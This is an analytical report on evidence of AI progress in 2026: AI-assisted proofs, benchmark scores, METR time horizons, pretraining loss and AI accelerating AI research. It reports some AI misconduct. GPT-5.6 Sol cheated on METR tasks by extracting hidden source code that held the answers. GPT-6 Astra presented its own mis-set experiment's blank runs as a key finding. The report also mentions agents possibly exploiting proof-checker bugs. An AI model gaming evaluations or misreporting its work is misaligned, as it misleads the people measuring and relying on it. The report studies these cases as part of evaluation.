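| Improving the written explanation | People working with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent |
| Checking, simplifying and generalising the proof | Outside mathematicians |
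| Showing that δ can be 0.014 | Will Sawin of Princeton |

Alon and colleagues found the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" in one place, where it used several prime numbers. Sawin noticed after reading it that one is enough. New proofs often have unneeded complications like this, and this one suggests that the model wasn't reproducing a polished argument from its training data.

An experiment done after OpenAI's announcement gives some support to Kambhampati's likely reply, that the model only combined known pieces. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) set many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on the same problem without internet access. Google had released that model in February, three months before the announcement. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds, arrived at the same central approach, and wrote a 22-page draft. The researchers knew by then that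 the conjecture was false, which may have affected how they set the task. Still, if a second company's model could assemble the same pieces, they were probably within reach of anyone who knew both fields well. Yet no human expert had put them together in this way, and choosing pieces from a distant field and making them fit is a large part of what mathematicians mean by an idea.

### Checking 17 million lines

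The Riemann hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If it is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most about √x, multiplied by a factor that grows very slowly. People and the model shared the work more closely on this problem than on the unit distance problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, in which he says he steered the project towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, for example by suggesting that a certain chain of operations should be about √X steps long, where X is the length of the sum under study. Alpöge's timeline of the advances begins with a result from OpenAI on 6 October, so Anthropic's model had earlier work to build on.

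Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step is explicit enough for a computer to check. It runs to 17 million lines. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the four things that had to be true for the proof to count:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics.
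2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The theorem it proves has to be that statement, and not something similar but easier. Two independent tools confirmed that it was.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several checkers, which different people wrote in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check needed more care than usual. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He hadn't seen an agent do so unasked. He had just built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it accepted this theorem. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems rest only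 on Lean's three standard axioms.

The proof is correct, but nobody can yet explain it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". OpenAI had a 1,147-page written proof of its Yang–Mills result but had not released it by 12 November. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing up an explanation. That is a loss for mathematics, and it also makes it harder to judge the model by Melanie Mitchell's standard of getting the right answer for the right reason, because people can't yet read the reasons.

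### A broken signature scheme and two benchmarks

Recall can't explain one of the main results in cryptography either. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which cryptographers measure in bits. Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the steps needed to break it from about 2^128 to about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody had put HAWK into use, and its designers withdrew it the next day. They had a strong reason to look for a flaw in the attack, so their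 withdrawal is good evidence that it works.

Scores on difficult benchmarks have risen just as sharply. Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, contains research-level mathematics problems. The best score on that tier in October 2025 was 13%, by GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the 2026 model. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many disciplines, the best model in the benchmark's original paper, from early 2025, scored 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, though it could use tools and the earlier models could not.

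These scores are weaker evidence against recall than results on open problems, because someone already knows the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam also test specialised knowledge, which a good student would recall too.

### The search-plus-checking objection

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they involve reasoning. On this view, the system succeeds because it has the computing power to generate an enormous number of candidate answers, and the rigour comes from a checker that rejects the bad ones.

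The objection is right that checking can make up for unreliable guesses. Suppose a proof takes 20 correct choices, each from 10 plausible options. A system that guesses blindly and can check only the finished proof would need around 10^20 attempts. If it could check each choice before making the next, it would need at most 200 guesses.

But a proof checker only checks whether a step is valid, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. A program could write valid steps forever without getting any closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis, so whatever proposes the steps has to pick promising ones. In the same example, a model that makes the right choice half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts, while one that makes it 90% of the time would succeed about once in eight. The second model needs very little search because it is better at choosing what to try.

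The objection applies particularly poorly to the unit distance proof. OpenAI says nobody had set the model up to search through proof strategies, and Alon and colleagues say it produced the mathematics in one shot. A program also couldn't have found the counterexample by testing arrangements of points, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, and no finite arrangement can refute it. The model needed an argument, and it had no automatic checker to test the argument against.

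It may have searched within its own chain of thought, of which OpenAI published only an abridged version. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, told Scientific American that AIs can try all known methods and keep going for longer than people "without getting overwhelmed". This persistence gives machines an advantage over people, but it isn't an alternative to reasoning, since mathematicians also try ideas and abandon them. People who deny that a system is reasoning when it proposes ideas, tests them and drops the bad ones should explain what is missing.

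Reliability is a better candidate for what might be missing. Tal Linzen judges reasoning by whether a system can apply a procedure reliably. Famous successes are poor evidence of reliability because companies announce the problems their models solve. If a model solved one of 200 problems it tried, that success would be remarkable, but we would learn more about how the model usually works from the 199 failures. This objection is also harder to dismiss for the Riemann hypothesis, where the work took weeks and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed.

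### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do the jobs of its own staff, which are closer to most people's work than number theory is. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks involved graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and designing research projects. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

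The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a model that meets 65% of the requirements still fails the task, because someone has to find and fix the remaining mistakes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a second round in November that included newer models. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

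A model can have a high average score without passing any task. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 82%, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95%, it would still fail two tasks in five. A fairly small improvement in quality could therefore turn many failures into passes. This has already happened with one task, basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues removed from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

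The kinds of mistakes the models made are more worrying than their scores. On the research tasks in November, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to review and revise it may not help much. In October, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A new employee might also set the budget too low, but most would wonder why so many results were blank.

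The test's eleven tasks all come from one organisation and can't represent all office work, and a single attempt without feedback is a stricter test than most employees face. When Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it had weeks to work and an expert guiding it, which may explain some of the contrast between brilliant mathematics and mediocre reports.

### Whether success depends on checkable answers

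The usual explanation for the contrast is that AI does well only on verifiable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch's October results fit this explanation, since the best models did well at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that called for broader judgement.

Taken strictly, though, the explanation fails in both directions. Some successes had no automatic check. The Olympiad proofs and the unit distance proof were in ordinary language, so people had to read them to know whether they were right. No simple program can decide whether a chart is clear enough to publish, either. A defender could say that training on checkable problems gave the models skills that carried over to these tasks. That is plausible, but it would mean that success isn't confined to checkable tasks, and the question would then be how far those skills carry over.

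Some failures came on tasks with a clear measure of success. In the experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a way of training models that matched the gains from a recent human invention they had never seen. A computer could measure the gains, and the agents spent thousands of dollars on computing, but the best of them achieved only 15% of the human method's gains. Success is also clear in the strategy video game Slay the Spire, where each run is won or lost. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

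The explanation would be better if it accounted for how much time and effort each check takes and how much it reveals. One independent checker got through the whole Riemann proof in less than half an hour, and a proof checker generally identifies the step that failed. A machine learning experiment can take hours or days, and a disappointing result doesn't show whether the idea was bad or the settings were wrong. A research report may get no useful assessment until a colleague reads it. Models seem to do best on work where mistakes can be found quickly and easily, which is also where people learn fastest.

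Even this version leaves out the choice of problem. Erdős, Riemann and the designers of HAWK supplied questions that experts already considered important, and the models only had to answer them. At Epoch, part of the job was deciding which experiments were worth running and which results were worth reporting, and the models did that part badly.

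## Measured trends in capability

Measuring how fast AI systems are improving requires a scale that can compare old and new models. A single result, such as a new mathematical proof, shows only what one system can do at its best. Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty for this. Models solved nearly all of even the hardest tier of FrontierMath within about a year, and a test can't measure further progress once every model passes it. Researchers have therefore tried measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, combining many benchmarks into one score, and tracking how well base models predict text.

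### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues at METR, 2025) proposed the best-known of these measures, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

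1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
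3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula, where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half. If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.6, it would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

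METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. A straight line on that plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary. When GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an employee who knew the code might need much less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

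### From minutes to a working week

The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, recalculated the estimates using more tasks. The table gives some of its results and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

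| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

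*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, extended the series with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

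Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic:

time needed = log₂(target length ÷ current length) × doubling time

A working month is about 167 hours. To reach that, a 16-hour horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings. That takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 24 if it doubles every seven.

METR's January figures put the doubling time of AI models' task horizons at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this apparent speedup comes from the choice of tasks, as the older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. Switching to the new set alone lowered one GPT-4 version's measured horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

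Some doublings of the time horizon also require less improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes progress look faster in any trend that starts in 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes. But o3 was already past this range, and the estimates still doubled about every four months from o3 to Opus 4.6.

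The shape of the trend is less certain than its direction. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. An online analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, accepts METR's main result but argues that the data aren't enough to determine which shape is right. A future levelling-off is particularly hard to rule out, because the early part of an S-curve looks like steady doubling.

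### Where the measurement broke down

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model sometimes fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring, only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. One or two lucky successes on such tasks can move the whole curve, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

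Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how cheating attempts are treated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
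| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success includes results that don't show the model could solve the tasks honestly. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as robust, and concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of competing models. That seems a sensible guess, but it can't be used as evidence for the trend because it was partly based on the trend.

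The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) suggested that noise in them might make the best models' horizons about 30% too high, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. METR also averages only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

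An error that affects all the models equally hardly changes the doubling time, which moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach any given task length by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

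### Other kinds of work

Almost all of METR's tasks involve programming and can be scored automatically. METR (2026) reported that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision is poor. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, so a short time horizon in one field may only mean that AI will reach a given level there later. If screen use improved as fast as programming, a 40- to 100-fold gap would take 19 to 24 months to close at the faster doubling time and three to four years at the slower one. Progress may be slower, especially on physical tasks like making coffee, where robots need data that the web doesn't supply.

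The November update also included tasks that call for judgement, which Newsroom America describes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results agree with Epoch AI's trial of its own staff's work, where models were also poor at deciding what was worth investigating. The philosophy result is easier to interpret because of the comparison with people. "Useful to METR" is a demanding standard for a test design, and plenty of competent researchers might fail it on a first try. Still, designing evaluations is part of AI research, and a model that can't do it isn't ready to replace researchers who can. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist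 and longtime critic of AI evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

### Combining many benchmarks

Another way round the problem of short-lived benchmarks is to join them together. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. An index of this kind rests on a curve much like METR's:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

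Here s is how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Unlike METR's curve, which bases difficulty on human working hours, this method estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither takes the other's test. A third model takes both and scores 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If s is 1 for both tests, the third model is 2.2 points above the old model and 2.2 below the new one, so the new model is 4.4 points ahead of the old one.

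The index is a good use of patchy data, but a point on its scale has no meaning outside that scale. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be as useful, or as hard to achieve, as a rise from 140 to 150. Developers also try to do well on the tests that produce the scores. If they concentrate on the kinds of tasks in those tests, the index will rise faster than general ability.

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found some evidence of it. Three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, rose at a steady rate throughout. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

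In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found that the ECI slope of OpenAI's best models roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Some people attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents helping with its research, which METR investigated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's change, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, each company sped up once, and we shouldn't expect the slope to keep doubling.

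Some analysts convert ECI scores into time horizons, which gives estimates for models METR hasn't tested. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these conversions with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

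Part of the gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR found that agents do much worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, practical ability would trail the trend by about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate. The slower growth is the more serious challenge, since it would mean that practical ability is falling further behind. But four months is a short period, and employees may give AI harder work as it improves.

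### OpenAI's loss figures

The remaining measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which falls as a base model gets better at predicting the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that this loss doesn't measure success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it still matches the performance people see in practice.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is what to track. He also wanted companies to use loss to set common limits that they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

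The table shows the values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with each loss converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The start of groundbreaking results in mathematics |
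| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet reached |

The differences look tiny for such large changes in ability. One reason is that much of any text is easy to predict, so a small average improvement may come from a large improvement on the few tokens that are hard to predict.

The speed of the recent decline in loss attracted more attention than the loss values. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take less than six months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

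gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply that research together with computing power it had been unable to use well, and release several larger models in quick succession. The sharp bend would then show progress that had been held back and not a sevenfold increase in the speed of research.

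The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from 2026, so loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year between them. That is about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. A backlog eventually runs out, so if loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, delayed research will no longer be enough to explain it.

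The bend might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry, and that OpenAI admits its test data, taken from its own code, is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some improvement after GPT-4, but it wouldn't explain a fall that began two years later.

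### Why the measures disagree

The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the tasks they could complete grew from a few minutes long to several hours. Reasoning models also arrived in this period, which the loss alone would not have shown.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article comparing loss with Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI.

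| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but came third on the index. The first three had almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. Kaplan also objects to a limit based on loss because a company could change its measured loss by adjusting its training data or the format of the test. Such a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he says may be more dangerous than better pretraining. He would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring. Companies also measure loss on their own private code, so one can compare how fast loss falls at each company but not the loss values.

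Loss began to fall much faster in 2026, yet ECI and METR's own index, MCI, show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR suggested a reason. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token, while most benchmarks let it write thousands before it answers, and models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. In 2024 and 2025, models may have improved mainly by using those tokens better. If that source of progress slowed just as prediction began to improve faster, the indices could have kept rising at the same rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

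If the hypothesis is right, the capability indices have risen smoothly partly by coincidence, as one kind of progress took over from another. Capabilities could then improve faster, if companies apply the newer reinforcement learning to the better base models and gain from both at once, or more slowly, if progress on both slows down.

### No known value for superintelligence

None of these measures has a score that would indicate superintelligence. The time horizon comes closest to an intuitive unit, but it compares AI with competent people who are new to a project, whereas superintelligence means being much better than the best people. A model could complete every task that METR's contractors can, however long, and still produce worse ideas than a leading scientist. METR also can't time people on tasks that no person can do, so the measure stops working at the point where superintelligence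 would begin to show.

ECI can rank a new model above an old one, but no ECI score is known to correspond to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The benchmarks behind it also stop distinguishing between models once all of them score close to 100%. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could link the mathematics to a loss of 0.76 only after its model had done it. Its expectation for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess, though it could soon be tested.

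Forecasters who extend these trends therefore have to choose which level of capability to forecast. For time horizons, changing the chosen task length by a factor of ten shifts the forecast date by a year if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by almost two years if it is seven months.

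## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that progress will continue at a predictable pace. AI that does AI research could change that pace, so this skill matters more to the date of superintelligence than any other. A system with this skill could investigate why robots are bad at fitting things together, such as a light bulb and its socket, and then work on whatever else AI still can't do. Current weaknesses would then be a poor guide to what AI will lack in a few years, unless some of them are too hard for the automated researchers as well.

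Experts disagree about how far this will go. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes some observers who expect a rapid acceleration and others who regard the use of AI in research as a "mundane extension" of existing software.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't test them itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

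Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
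| AECI, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made almost two years of progress in a year if it moved at 1.9 times the old pace, and about 13 months' worth if it moved at 1.1 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies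 tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

It is harder to establish how much of the increase is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train the models) doesn't explain it. It thinks other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, an estimate it calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

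Outsiders can't check the judgement either. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, so Anthropic couldn't rewrite the result. But a reader who doubts the 80% can't tell whether the hidden evidence would be persuasive.

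Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement is some reassurance that METR didn't misread the data, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates rest on Anthropic's records.

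### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose each had supplied half of past growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ + (½ × 3) = 2. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three.
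2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the necessary factor may be about 10.

A factor of 10 here is like giving each researcher ten days of work time for every calendar day. In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff voted with emoji, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra finds the two figures surprisingly close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

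There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In an early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with later tools, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, but neither result clearly differed from zero. The true gain may have been larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to benefit most from AI often dropped out of the study. In a separate survey published in May (METR, 2026), people said that AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

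Records of output are better evidence than polls, though they cover only part of the job. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the increase still implies productivity more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree. Tom's Hardware reports a more specific result, from an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

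METR's result still surprised some well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He had also thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's researchers were working even four times as fast, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

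### The objection from late reinforcement learning

The capability index shows that progress sped up, but the cause could be something other than AI's help. As described earlier, nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning steepened each company's trend once, later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The change in Anthropic's trend also appears in Epoch's public index, so this objection doesn't depend on secret data. If AI agents had doubled the industry's pace a second time, the leading models would now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. OpenAI has capable agents too, so one would expect its trend to have steepened a second time if agents were the cause.

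METR already accepts part of this. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. Reinforcement learning could have started the faster progress, and AI assistance could be sustaining it. However, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026 are redacted.

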